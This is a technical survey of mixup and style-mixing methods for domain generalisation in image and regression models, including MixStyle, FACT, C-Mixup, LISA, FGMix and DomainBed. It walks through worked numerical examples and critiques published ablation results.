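In *FIXED*, Lu and colleagues raise two objections to mixup and manifold mixup. The first is that blending combines domain and class information without distinguishing them, so a blend's position may not match its label. The second is that a class from one domain may lie close to a different class from another domain, and blending then produces noisy points with misleading labels.

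An invented example with a single feature shows both problems. In photographs, the feature is 0 for class 0 and 2 for class 1. In sketches, it is 4 higher for each class, so the values are 4 and 6. A blend of two-thirds class 0 photograph and one-third class 1 sketch has the value ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 6 = 2. This is the same value as a class 1 photograph, but the blend's label is two-thirds class 0.

Mixing only same-label pairs doesn't avoid the problem. An equal blend of a class 0 photograph and a class 0 sketch averages the domain cue as intended, but the result also falls at 2, among the class 1 photographs, with a label that is entirely class 0.

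Suppose the network has already removed the sketch offset, so that class 0 is at 0 and class 1 is at 2 in both domains. The first blend is then at ⅔, a third of the way from class 0 to class 1, which matches its label of one-third class 1. The same-label blend stays at 0, which matches its label of class 0.

FIXED follows this order. It first learns domain-invariant features with a method called DANN, in which a discriminator tries to identify the domain from the features while the feature extractor learns to make it fail. It then blends those features, and the class labels with them, for random pairs in each batch. To keep the classes further apart, it replaces the usual loss with a *large-margin* loss of the form

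max{0, γ − d}

where d is an example's approximate distance from the boundary with another class, counted as negative on the wrong side, and γ is the desired distance. An example adds to the loss until it is at least γ from the boundary.

The ablation on PACS, averaged over three runs, gives these accuracies:

| Training method | Usual loss | Large-margin loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 81.2% | 82.5% |
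| Mixup on the input images | 80.9% | 83.3% |
| DANN, no mixing | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| DANN and mixing of its features (FIXED) | | 85.7% |

Mixing images without the margin did slightly worse than ERM, and the margin helped mixup about twice as much as it helped ERM. These results are consistent with the objection about noisy points but don't prove it. The last two rows both use DANN with the same margin loss and differ only in feature mixing, which added 2.4 points on average. About half of that gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 78.5% to 83.5%.

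Mixing does seem to help here, but not by cancelling domain cues. The discriminator is meant to remove the domain information, and Lu and colleagues present mixing as a way to add variety to the class information that remains. They also tested a version that replaced DANN with CORAL, which matches the correlations between features across domains. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four image styles, that version did almost as well without the margin loss as FIXED did with it.

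Removing domain information before mixing is risky when domain and label are strongly correlated. In Waterbirds, a feature that identifies the bird also predicts the background about 95% of the time, so penalising features that predict the background also penalises features that identify the bird. FIXED is better suited to data in which every domain has a similar mix of classes.

Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization*, mix features when there is only one training domain. They assume that no test images are available but that the test domain can be described in words, such as "art painting". CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, turns the description into a vector. The method shifts a batch of image features so that their average equals this vector, finds the directions in which the shifted features vary most, and projects the original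 features onto those directions. It then mixes the original features of one image with the projected features of another, and mixes their labels too.

When trained only on the photographs in PACS, the method averaged 56.5% accuracy on the other three domains without the mixing step. With mixing, it averaged 60.3% according to the results table and 59.8% according to the text, a gain of more than three points either way. The gain can't have come from averaging cues from different training domains, since there was only one. The second "domain" in each blend was the network's own photograph features, adjusted using a phrase.

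### Blending image style

MixStyle separates an image's style from its content before blending. It relies on the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the early layers of an image network, which capture much of an image's style. A *channel* is the grid of one filter's responses across the image. This observation comes from work on style transfer, where software repaints a photograph in the manner of a given painting.

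For two images with feature maps f₁ and f₂, MixStyle computes each channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ over all positions, blends these statistics, and applies them to the first image:

β = λμ(f₁) + (1 − λ)μ(f₂)

γ = λσ(f₁) + (1 − λ)σ(f₂)

MixStyle(f₁, f₂) = γ · (f₁ − μ(f₁)) / σ(f₁) + β

The mixed example keeps the first image's label. Suppose one of the first image's channels has the values 1, 1, 3, 3, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the same channel in the second image has mean 6 and standard deviation 3. With λ = ½, the new mean is 4 and the new standard deviation is 2, so the channel becomes 2, 2, 6, 6. The channel keeps its pattern of low and high values and takes on none of the second image's pattern, such as the outline of an object.

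The same formula can mishandle a cue that pixel averaging handles well. If we applied it directly to the pixels of a green 3 and a red 2, we would get a dimmer green 3 on a reddish background, not a yellow 3. The green 3's red channel is 0 everywhere, so it has no pattern to rescale, and the second image's red would spread evenly over the whole picture. MixStyle avoids this case by working on hidden features, but it changes only what the channel statistics capture.

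*Domain Generalization with MixStyle* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws the mixing weight from Beta(0.1, 0.1). About 81% of draws lie within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, so MixStyle usually either leaves the style almost unchanged or replaces it almost completely. This makes it closer to swapping than to averaging. In the linear model with a leaked cue, keeping the cue's full variation was an advantage.

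Swapping also creates counterexamples. If every training image of a 3 has one background colour and every 7 has another, LISA has no suitable pairs to blend. MixStyle can give a 3 the colour statistics of a 7 while keeping its label. This relies on the designer's assumption that channel statistics are irrelevant to the label, which doesn't come from the training data.

Zhou and colleagues compared MixStyle with other kinds of mixing on PACS, using the same network, ResNet-18, and the same training set-up:

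| Training method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 77.0% | 75.9% | 96.0% | 69.2% | 79.5% |
| Mixup | 76.8% | 74.9% | 95.8% | 66.6% | 78.5% |
| Mixup, labels not blended | 74.7% | 72.3% | 93.0% | 69.2% | 77.3% |
| CutMix | 74.6% | 71.8% | 95.6% | 65.3% | 76.8% |
| Manifold mixup | 75.6% | 70.1% | 93.5% | 65.4% | 76.2% |
| MixStyle, random pairs | 82.3% | 79.0% | 96.3% | 73.8% | 82.8% |
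| MixStyle, cross-domain pairs | 84.1% | 78.8% | 96.1% | 75.9% | 83.7% |

Blending pixels, patches or general hidden features did worse than no blending, and blending style did better. The domains of PACS differ mainly in style, so MixStyle should work on this kind of data. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the other methods were run with the settings recommended in their original papers, which were not chosen for PACS. They were also run in their standard form, so the table doesn't test mixing examples that share a label but come from different domains.

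The third row was meant to check whether MixStyle performs better only because it leaves labels unchanged. It is a poor check because the mixing weight was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so, as described, the label would belong to the fainter image in half of the blends.

Manifold mixup came last here, whereas Lu and colleagues found it slightly better than mixup. They applied it in deeper layers, which carry more information about the class, so the choice of layer may explain the difference.

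Choosing partners from other domains rather than at random added 0.9 points to MixStyle on PACS. In a longer paper, *MixStyle Neural Networks for Domain Generalization and Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe random and cross-domain pairs as performing comparably. They attribute this to sub-domains within each domain, which mean that two images from one domain can still differ in style. The comparison is weak evidence on whether crossing domains matters, because with three equally common training domains, two-thirds of random pairs already cross domains.

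Some newer methods swap styles instead of averaging them. *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each feature map the channel statistics of another image in the batch, which is MixStyle with λ = 0. The method then penalises the network for representing the original and restyled versions differently, which targets the cue more directly than mixing does. It also filters channels and adds several other loss terms, and the paper gives no result for the swap alone.

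### Blending amplitude and keeping phase

Another group of methods defines style through the Fourier transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an *amplitude*, its strength, and a *phase*, which fixes where its crests fall. A picture rebuilt from its phases alone still shows recognisable outlines, while one rebuilt from its amplitudes alone usually doesn't. FACT, a method from 2021, therefore blends the amplitudes of two images and keeps the phases of the first:

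Ã = λA(x₁) + (1 − λ)A(x₂)

x̃ = F⁻¹(Ã, P(x₁))

Here A and P are the amplitudes and phases, and F⁻¹ turns them back into an image. The second image's share is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a chosen limit.

This definition of style includes the one in MixStyle. For an image with H × W pixels, each colour channel satisfies

μ = A(0) / HW

σ² = Σ A(u)² / (HW)²

where A(0) is the amplitude of the constant part and the sum runs over all other waves. The amplitudes determine the mean and standard deviation, and they also record how much of the variation is coarse and how much is fine. Blending them averages an overall tint exactly, because the tint of an image is its set of channel means. It can also change the texture of a background. But the phases describe the layout of the entire picture, including the shoreline behind a bird. If the spurious cue is an object or a scene, much of it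 remains in the part that FACT keeps.

Xu and Tian (2023), in *Semantic-Aware Mixup for Domain Generalization*, sometimes blend the phases too. Their rule for what to blend depends on whether the two images share a domain and a label. The table gives the rule and the accuracy on PACS after reversing one choice at a time, for example by keeping the amplitudes where the rule blends them. The full method reached 88.55%.

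| Pair | Amplitude | Accuracy if reversed | Phase | Accuracy if reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same domain, same label | Kept | 88.07% | Blended | 88.20% |
| Same domain, different labels | Kept | 87.87% | Blended | 88.26% |
| Different domains, same label | Blended | 88.32% | Blended | 88.03% |
| Different domains, different labels | Blended | 87.88% | Kept | 87.75% |

The pairs in the third row are the ones that matter for the cancellation argument, because blending their amplitudes should average two styles while the label stays fixed. Blending them raised accuracy by only 0.23 points, but the rule seldom applies. With seven equally common classes, only about one random pair in seven shares a label. None of the eight changes lowered accuracy by more than 0.8 points. The full method's standard deviation over three runs was between 0.18 and 0.66 points for each test domain,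 so many of these differences could be noise. All eight changes lowered accuracy, but this is also weak evidence, because the same would happen with any rule chosen for having the best score.

The full method beat plain training by 4.5 points, but part of that gain may come from another component, which trains the network to give similar predictions for the original and altered images. Xu and Tian did not report results without that component.

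The phase formula, as written, also averages phases like ordinary numbers, even though they are angles. Two waves with phases of 170° and −170° are only 20° apart, but their average is 0°, which is nearly opposite to both. This may contribute to the chaotic images that appeared when the method blended the phases of pairs that differed in both domain and label.

Published descriptions of FACT also disagree about its labels. Xu and Tian write its formula with blended labels, while Lu and colleagues say it leaves labels unchanged. Only unchanged labels fit the premise that phase carries the class, since an image with the phases of a dog should then count fully as a dog.

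### When the label depends on style

MixStyle, FACT, semantic-aware mixup and the method of Pei and colleagues all assume that style and content can be separated and that the label depends on content. Plain mixup, CutMix and manifold mixup don't need this assumption. FIXED instead assumes that a network can learn features that reveal the class but not the domain.

The algebra of MixStyle doesn't guarantee that it separates content from style. Any feature map equals its normalised pattern multiplied by σ, plus μ. Calling the pattern "content" and the statistics "style" is an interpretation that can be wrong. If a channel responds to cell nuclei, its mean rises with the number of nuclei in the image. In a tissue sample, crowded nuclei may be a sign of a tumour, and swapping the means would then train the network to ignore that sign.

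Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they applied MixStyle to deeper layers. In ResNet-18, which has four blocks of layers, applying MixStyle after each of the first three raised accuracy on PACS from 79.5% to 82.8%, but applying it after all four lowered accuracy to 75.6%. Plots of the channel statistics showed images grouped by domain in the first three blocks and by class in the fourth.

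The architecture explains why the last block is different. A standard ResNet averages each channel after the fourth block and passes only those averages to its final classifier, so the channel means at that point hold all the evidence for the class. Applied there, MixStyle replaces μ(f₁) with λμ(f₁) + (1 − λ)μ(f₂). This is manifold mixup on the classifier's inputs, except that the label still comes entirely from the first image. MixStyle is active in half of the training passes, and λ is below ½ in half of those. So in about a quarter of passes, the classifier's input comes mostly from the second image but the label comes from the first.

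Which layers carry style rather than content also depended on the task. In person re-identification, which matches pictures of the same person from different cameras, MixStyle worked best when applied after the first two blocks, raising the retrieval score from 19.3 to 23.8. Adding the third block, which had helped on PACS, reduced the score to 22.0, and adding the fourth as well reduced it to 10.2. Clothing may be part of the reason, because MixStyle treats its colours and textures as style even though they help to tell people apart.

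In some tasks, such as detecting AI-generated images, style is nearly all that matters. A generated dog and a photographed dog have the same content but differ in faint traces left by the generator. Many detectors use the frequency spectrum to find these traces, and FACT uses the same spectrum to represent style. A method that gave fake images the amplitudes of real ones but kept the label "fake" could erase the traces that the detector needs.

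Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HiMix*, blend pixels for this task and label the result in an unusual way:

x̃ = λx_fake + (1 − λ)x_real, with the label "fake"

Blending is meant to obscure what the pictures show while preserving the generator's traces. The detector was trained on real photographs and on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, then tested on images from eight. With everything else in place, adding the blends raised average accuracy from 89.1% to 97.6%. Blending real images only with each other reduced the share of fakes detected at a 1% false-alarm rate from 94.8% to 79.6%, so the fake part of the blend matters.

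This is the largest gain from a mixing step in any of these ablations, and it required neither same-label pairs nor several training domains. Obscuring the content is unlikely to explain it. The fake images were generated from the same 1,000 class names as the real photographs, so a picture's subject should have been little help in detecting fakes. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the blends help because they are difficult examples close to the boundary between real and fake.

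Their best results came from Beta(0.1, 0.1), the same distribution as in MixStyle, and accuracy fell with more even blends. Under this distribution, about a quarter of the blends contain less than 0.1% of the fake image. These are in effect real photographs labelled "fake", yet the detector still rarely flagged real images. At a threshold set for 1% false alarms on the main benchmark, it flagged 0.75% and 1.13% of the images in two other collections of real pictures.

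## Why a model might transfer to a domain it never saw

A model trained on images from three hospitals can work at a fourth for two reasons. Its predictions may not depend on the features that distinguish the hospitals, so it doesn't matter how the fourth differs in those features. Or the fourth hospital's images may fall between those of the other three, so that the blended training images already cover them. Either would raise the test score, but the second stops helping once the new domain lies outside the range of the blends.

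### Red and blue in training, green at test

An example from the C-Mixup paper separates the two. Yao and colleagues colour pictures of objects, and the task is to predict each object's angle of rotation. The training objects are red or blue and the test objects are green. (They offer this as an illustration and give no score for it.) A blend of pure red and pure blue is

λ(1, 0, 0) + (1 − λ)(0, 0, 1) = (λ, 0, 1 − λ)

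which is a shade of purple for any λ strictly between 0 and 1. No blend contains any green, so only ignoring colour can help.

A model that ignores the difference between red and blue can still fail on green objects. Suppose the training objects stand on a black background. The green channel is then zero in every training image, so gradient descent never adjusts the weights attached to it. A model could add the red and blue channels and find the object's outline in the sum. It would treat red and blue objects alike, but a green object would contribute nothing to the sum, as if the picture were empty. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs would probably do better, but the improvement would come from the pretraining, after which the network already responds to outlines in many colours.

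### Choosing partners when labels are continuous

C-Mixup addresses regression, where labels are numbers such as angles or prices. Same-label mixing doesn't directly apply because two examples rarely have exactly the same label. Mixing random pairs is also a poor fit. For example, blending a left-facing chair with a right-facing one produces an image of two faint chairs, and the angle halfway between theirs describes neither.

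C-Mixup therefore favours partners with similar labels. For example i, it draws partner j with probability

P(j | i) ∝ exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)² / 2σ²)

and then blends the inputs and labels as usual. This is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped curve centred on the example's own label, and the bandwidth σ controls its width. Here is an invented case with σ = 0.1, an example whose label is 0.50, and a dataset of four:

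| Partner's label | 0.50 (itself) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative weight | 1 | 0.980 | 0.607 | 0.0003 |
| Probability | 38.7% | 37.9% | 23.4% | 0.01% |

With a very small bandwidth, C-Mixup pairs nearly every example with itself and becomes ERM. With a very large bandwidth, all partners are equally likely, so it becomes random-pair mixup.

The formula doesn't use domain labels, so nobody has to record them, but whether a pair crosses domains is left to chance. If most red objects point one way, a partner with a similar angle will usually be red too. In the linear model, pairing examples with the same label, regardless of colour, left the balance between shape and colour exactly as it was under ERM. The same holds for continuous labels if the average of each feature changes linearly with the label. Blending examples with equal labels then shrinks the scatter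 around those averages by the same factor for every feature, so all the weights grow in the same proportion.

### Two domains with opposite cues

Theorem 3 in the C-Mixup paper avoids this problem by assuming that the best partner always has the opposite cue. Each input consists of true features z, which determine the label apart from some noise, and cue features a, which don't affect it. Every example (z, a) in one training domain has a near-twin in the other, with almost the same z and almost exactly −a. Since the twins have nearly equal labels, a small enough bandwidth makes C-Mixup pair them almost every time. The cue in the blend is then

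λa + (1 − λ)(−a) = (2λ − 1)a

With a = 3 and λ = 0.7, for instance, the blend has a cue of 1.2. The proof fixes λ at ½, so the cue vanishes. If λ were drawn from Beta(2, 2) instead, a fifth of the cue's variance would remain.

Under these conditions, Yao and colleagues prove that C-Mixup has lower error than random-pair mixup and than a version that picks partners with similar inputs. The theorem includes no comparison with ERM.

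The theorem requires near-twins with opposite cues, which real datasets seldom contain, and very little noise. The spread of the true features must exceed the noise by a factor that grows as n^(5/2), where n is the number of twin pairs. For 1,000 pairs, this factor is about 32 million, before including the theorem's other constants.

A more basic limitation is that the pooled training data contain no spurious correlation. Each domain reverses the cue's relation to the label in the other, so the correlation across both is essentially zero. With unlimited data, ERM would also give the cue no weight. The theorem is about irrelevant features that make the fitted weights less accurate when data are limited. Removing these features is useful, and a model without them is safe for any value of a, but this is a different problem from the one in Waterbirds or Colored MNIST.

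### C-Mixup on five datasets

Yao and colleagues tested C-Mixup on one synthetic dataset and four real ones. In the synthetic dataset, RCF-MNIST, the model predicts the rotation of a picture of clothing, with angles scaled to run from 0 to 1. In training, 80% of the images with angle g have the colour (g, 0, 1 − g), so larger angles are redder, and the rest have the reverse. The test set swaps the proportions.

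The other datasets have unseen test domains. In PovertyMap, the model estimates wealth from satellite images of new countries. In Crime, it predicts violent crime rates in new US states. In SkillCraft, it predicts how quickly players of a strategy game act, and the test players come from new skill leagues. In DTI, it predicts how strongly drugs bind to proteins, training on data from 2013 to 2018 and testing on data from 2019 and 2020.

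The table gives the average error for RCF-MNIST and the result on the worst test domain for the other datasets. RMSE is root-mean-square error (lower is better), and R is the correlation between predictions and labels (higher is better). The last column shows the best of six methods designed to make models robust to differences between domains.

| Dataset | ERM | Random-pair mixup | C-Mixup | Best of six others |
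| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RCF-MNIST (RMSE) | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.146 | 0.153 |
| PovertyMap (R) | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Crime (RMSE) | 0.173 | 0.154 | 0.146 | 0.152 |
| SkillCraft (RMSE) | 10.18 | 9.21 | 7.36 | 7.44 |
| DTI (R) | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.458 | 0.443 |

C-Mixup comes first on all five datasets, and none of the six other methods beats ERM on all of them. Some of C-Mixup's leads are small. On PovertyMap, it is 0.03 ahead of ERM, but both results have a standard deviation of 0.07 across five ways of splitting the countries. On SkillCraft, its lead over the next-best method is smaller than the variation between runs.

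RCF-MNIST is the only one of the five datasets with a known spurious cue, and its test set has no unseen colours. ERM's error was 0.111 when the test colours followed the training pattern, and reversing that pattern raised it by 0.051, to 0.162. C-Mixup removed 0.016 of that increase, a little under a third.

Cancelling the colours probably did not produce this gain. Two images with nearly the same angle follow opposite colour rules in only 32% of cases (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and blending barely changes the average colour at each angle. The mixing operation also mattered. AutoMix, which learns how to combine two images, achieved most of the improvement over ERM with random partners, reaching 0.152.

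The Crime result is puzzling for another reason. The crime rates appear to run from 0 to 1, and the chosen bandwidth was 1. On that scale, even the partner with the most different label gets 61% of the weight of one with an identical label, so C-Mixup was close to random-pair mixup. It still beat random-pair mixup by 0.008, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.001. The bandwidth for SkillCraft was 0.0005. If it applied to reaction times in the units of the reported errors, nearly every example would have been paired with itself, which is equivalent to ERM. But ERM did much worse than C-Mixup, so the code presumably rescaled those labels first.

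Two other results suggest that C-Mixup's benefit doesn't depend on domain cues. On DTI, Yao and colleagues also tried choosing partners with similar inputs, which by their own account tends to pair examples within one domain. Average R was 0.465 with random partners, 0.478 with similar inputs and 0.498 with similar labels, so matching inputs, which shouldn't cancel domain cues, gave about 40% of the gain from matching labels. C-Mixup also helped on ordinary test data with no change of domain, where it improved on the best earlier method by an average of 6.6%, compared with 5.8% on the datasets with shifts. Mixing examples with similar labels avoids badly labelled blends, and that alone could account for much of both improvements.

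Yao and colleagues measured invariance on Crime and SkillCraft by comparing the hidden features of examples with similar labels from different domains. C-Mixup's features differed less between domains than those of earlier invariance methods. This is the best support for their explanation, but features that are better for the task could also differ less between domains.

C-Mixup uses labels to choose partners, so wrong labels could lead to poor matches. In tests on three datasets with added label noise, it still beat ERM and random-pair mixup. *RC-Mixup* (2024) combines C-Mixup with methods that select the cleaner training examples.

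### Moving examples around a cluster centre

Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, propose an alternative to C-Mixup that comes from *anchor regression*, a method between ignoring a cue and covering it. Anchor regression splits a model's errors into the average error of each domain and the remainder. It minimises

(sum of squared remainders) + γ · (sum of squared domain averages)

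With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ pushes the average error in every training domain towards zero. For linear models, this protects against shifts in the directions in which the training domains already differ, up to a size that depends on γ.

Anchor Data Augmentation (ADA) turns this into a way of generating examples. It groups the data with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, so it doesn't need domain labels. It then moves each example towards or away from the centre m of its cluster:

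x̃ = m + (x − m)/√γ

The label moves in the same way relative to the cluster's average label. An example at 5 in a cluster centred on 3 moves to 4 when γ = 4 and to 7 when γ = ¼. The second move extrapolates, which C-Mixup never does. ADA draws γ evenly between 1/α and α, where α is a tunable setting.

In a linear model with fixed clusters, the moves leave each cluster's average error unchanged and multiply the squared remainders by 1/γ, so averaging over the draws is equivalent to anchor regression with a strength of 1/E[1/γ]. That strength is only 1.08 for γ between ½ and 2, barely different from ordinary least squares, and about 2.2 for γ between 0.1 and 10. Any large benefit would therefore have to come from nonlinear models, which ADA is intended for.

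Schneider and colleagues repeated C-Mixup's experiments under the same conditions and found that ADA was competitive with or better than C-Mixup, though its gains on some datasets were marginal. ADA doesn't select mixing partners for having similar labels or coming from other domains. If its clusters coincide with the domains, it never mixes domains. Its results therefore also suggest that averaging cues across domains isn't essential for this kind of gain.

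### LISA's theorem for an unseen domain

In Theorem 2 of the LISA paper, which concerns new domains, Yao and colleagues assume that the new domain has the same spread Σ and class difference Δ as the training domains and differs only in position. The best slope for separating the classes is therefore still Σ⁻¹Δ. The threshold can still be wrong, because a model that gives the cue some weight will produce scores that are too high or too low throughout the new domain.

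The theorem states that LISA has a lower worst-class error there than ERM and random-pair mixup, apart from sampling error, if the new domain lies in a suitable direction. Consider the line from the centre of its class 0 to the average of the training data. That line must point largely along Δ̃, the class difference that training data show when colour and label are mixed up together. It may point along the true difference Δ only to a limited extent. ERM's slope is close to Σ⁻¹Δ̃ when the rare groups are small, so these are domains whose position affects ERM's scores strongly. In symbols, the condition is

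0 ≤ cor(Δ, Δ̃*) ≤ ξ · cor(Δ̃, Δ̃*)

where Δ̃* is twice the vector along that line, cor is correlation measured relative to Σ, and ξ = cor(Δ, Δ̃) as in Theorem 1. (This follows the proof. The theorem's statement swaps the two correlations with Δ̃*.) The proof also assumes that Δ̃* is as long as Δ̃, which the statement leaves out. In effect, the new domain may lie in a somewhat different direction from the training domains but no further away.

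Like Theorem 1, this theorem limits how far apart the classes can be and excludes a cue that is entirely separate from the true feature. It doesn't cover the red, blue and green objects either. On a black background, a red object's outline is in the red channel and a green object's is in the green channel, so the difference between classes changes with the domain.

The earlier example of a leaked cue shows how a new domain's position matters. The shape measurement was s = y + 0.5a + noise and the second input was t = a + noise, with colours a = ±1 in training. A new domain might have a more extreme colour, a = 2 or a = 3, for both classes. The accuracies below are for the class that the colour makes harder to identify.

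| Training data | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 64% | 39% | 18% |
| Same label, different colours, Beta(2, 2) | 73% | 60% | 45% |
| Balanced groups, no blending | 77% | 69% | 60% |
| Colour ignored completely | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Only the model that ignores colour completely keeps its accuracy however extreme the colour becomes. The others lose accuracy, but ERM loses it fastest, so the advantage of same-label mixing over ERM grows from 9 points to 27. Balanced sampling has a larger advantage over ERM, which also grows.

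### Moving the test domain further away

Yao and colleagues ran a similar test with real photographs from MetaShift, a dataset that sorts images by the objects and settings around the subject. The task was to tell cats from dogs, and the test images showed both with shelves. The training cats always appeared with sofas or beds. The training dogs came from one of four sets, ranging from dogs with cabinets and beds to dogs with surfboards, at increasing distances from the shelf images. MetaShift calculates the distance from how often its categories overlap. The worst-group accuracies were:

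| Distance | ERM | Best of four baselines | LISA | LISA's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.44 | 80.1% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 1.2 |
| 0.71 | 68.4% | 68.9% | 69.7% | 0.8 |
| 1.12 | 52.1% | 52.3% | 54.2% | 1.9 |
| 1.43 | 33.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 3.3 |

Yao and colleagues report the leads as relative gains of 1.5%, 1.2%, 3.6% and 9.6%, so the last one means that 37.5 is 9.6% larger than 34.2. The lead is much smaller in percentage points, although it still grows over the two larger distances. Yao and colleagues suggest that removing domain information matters more when the test domain is further away.

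The linear example partly supports that reading, since any method that reduces the weight on a cue should gain more as the cue becomes more extreme. But the test set has only 306 dog images and 235 cat images, so 3.3 points is about eight to ten images. Even LISA misclassified most images in the worse group at the largest distance.

It is also unclear how LISA could have cancelled the backgrounds here. It used only same-label pairs, so it combined cats on sofas with cats on beds. If sofas and beds appear only with cats, the mixed background still predicts "cat", as with the coloured digits, where each digit had its own background. The backgrounds may not have been completely separated by label, because Yao and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.49 for MetaShift, where complete separation would give 1. They also used CutMix to mix these images, which leaves each piece of background at full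 strength.

In the invariance test on MetaShift, a simple classifier could identify the domain from the model's outputs 68.0% of the time for ERM and 66.0% for LISA. On Colored MNIST, the drop from ERM to LISA was about 24 points. By this measure, LISA's small gain on MetaShift came with only a slight increase in invariance.

### Beyond the convex hull

The other explanation for transfer is that the blended examples cover the new domain. The *convex hull* of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Ordinary mixup can produce points only inside the hull of the training data, so it can give a model practice on a new domain only if that domain lies inside the hull.

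The convex hull of the training domains can have far fewer dimensions than the feature space. The averages of three domains form a triangle, which has two dimensions, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. Individual examples vary in many more directions, but the three averages differ in at most two, and the average of a fourth domain could easily lie outside that plane.

*Learning Gradient-based Mixup with Extrapolation toward Flatter Minima for Domain Generalization* (Peng and Pan, 2022) presents FGMix, a method that tries to extrapolate beyond the training domains by allowing negative mixing weights, as long as the weights add up to 1. For each new example, FGMix takes one image of the same class from each of the k training domains, combines their hidden features, and keeps the class label.

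FGMix calculates the weights from gradients. An example's gradient gives the direction in which the classifier's parameters would have to change to fit that example better. If two examples have similar gradients, learning one also helps with the other, so Peng and Pan take agreement as a sign of shared, domain-independent information. A small network scores how compatible each pair of gradients is. The examples with the highest total scores get the largest weights aᵢ, which are at first all positive and add up to 1. FGMix then spreads them out with a scaling factor κ:

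ãᵢ = κaᵢ − (κ − 1)/k

With κ = 3, weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 become −0.37, 1.13 and 0.23, which still add up to 1 apart from rounding. The least typical example now has a negative weight, so the combination moves away from it and leaves the convex hull. More even weights, such as 0.25, 0.4 and 0.35, become 0.08, 0.53 and 0.38 with the same κ, and the combination stays inside the hull.

Unconstrained extrapolation could produce features that resemble no real image. FGMix therefore learns κ and the scoring network with two objectives. One favours combinations on which the loss changes little when the classifier's parameters change slightly, because such flat regions are often associated with better performance on new data. The other trains a discriminator to distinguish the combinations from random draws around the training data, and rewards combinations that the discriminator misclassifies.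 This second objective keeps the new examples close to the training distribution, which limits how far the method can extrapolate.

Extrapolation also has a more basic limit, because combinations whose weights add up to 1 can go further along the directions in which the training examples differ but can't add a new direction. For example, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on red and blue give (1.5, 0, −0.5), which still contains no green.

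Along those directions, extrapolation can help a model learn to ignore a cue. In the leaked-cue example, interpolating between colours shrank the colour variation, so subtracting colour from the score did less to reduce the training loss. If we instead draw λ evenly between −1 and 2 for the same pairs of images, the variance of colour rises to 3 while that of the noise rises only to 2, so colour left in the score adds more to the loss. The accuracies in the new domains are then 78%, 72% and 65%, better than with interpolation or balanced sampling. Training a model to give the same answer across a wider range of the cue therefore discourages it from using the cue. FGMix chooses its weights differently, so this calculation is only a rough guide to it.

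Peng and Pan tested FGMix on five image datasets from DomainBed, a domain generalisation test suite, where it averaged 65.0% against 63.3% for ERM. They observe that the gains were largest on the harder datasets, where the shifts may be bigger: 3.1 points on TerraIncognita (wildlife photographs from camera traps) and 2.5 on Office-Home. But ERM scored lowest on DomainNet, at 40.9%, and FGMix gained only 1.2 points there. On TerraIncognita, plain manifold mixup, which only interpolates, scored 48.8%, compared with 49.2% for FGMix and 46.1% for ERM, so interpolating within the hull was enough to get most of FGMix's largest gain.

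## Results on domain generalisation benchmarks

Benchmarks measure accuracy in a new domain, so they can show whether mixup helps but not why. In the main comparisons, mixup has scored within about four points of ERM, higher on some datasets and lower on others. LISA beat ERM on all four datasets that Yao and colleagues took from WILDS. But on three of them the domain is almost unrelated to the label, so LISA had very little correlation to cancel.

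### Hiding one domain at a time

Researchers usually evaluate models with *leave-one-domain-out* testing, as described earlier for PACS. They use each domain in turn as the unseen test domain and average the results.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed to run this procedure under the same conditions for every method. It contains Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST (digits turned by different angles) and five datasets of more realistic images:

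| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images | Average per class and domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VLCS | 4 collections of photographs | 5 | 10,729 | 536 |
| PACS | Art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 7 | 9,991 | 357 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs | 65 | 15,588 | 60 |
| TerraIncognita | 4 camera-trap locations | 10 | 24,788 | 620 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles, including clip art and quick drawings | 345 | 586,575 | 283 |

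Researchers needed to compare methods under common conditions. Specialised methods had raised published accuracy on PACS from 69.2% in 2017 to 84.5% in 2019, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz then reached 85.7% with plain ERM. They credit a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning and strong data augmentation, including random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to greyscale.

### Choosing the model to test

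For each method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained models with 20 random combinations of settings. Someone then has to pick one, and the best model on the test domain is off limits, because in a real application nobody would have that data. They compared three rules:

- **Training-domain validation.** Hold back 20% of each training domain and pick the model that does best on those images.
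- **Cross-validation over domains.** Retrain each combination of settings with one training domain left out at a time, pick the combination with the best average on the left-out domains, and train it again on all of them.
- **Oracle.** Pick the model that does best on held-back images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, but it indicates how much accuracy the other rules miss.

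Colored MNIST shows how much the rule can matter. In DomainBed's version, as in the original, each domain is a set of digits with its own correlation between colour and label. Two of the three domains have similar correlations, and the third reverses them. When the third is the test domain, the validation images from the other two contain the same misleading colours as the training images, so the first rule favours models that rely on colour. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for features on which one classifier is best in every domain, scored 10.1% on the reversed domain under the first rule and 65.2% under the oracle.

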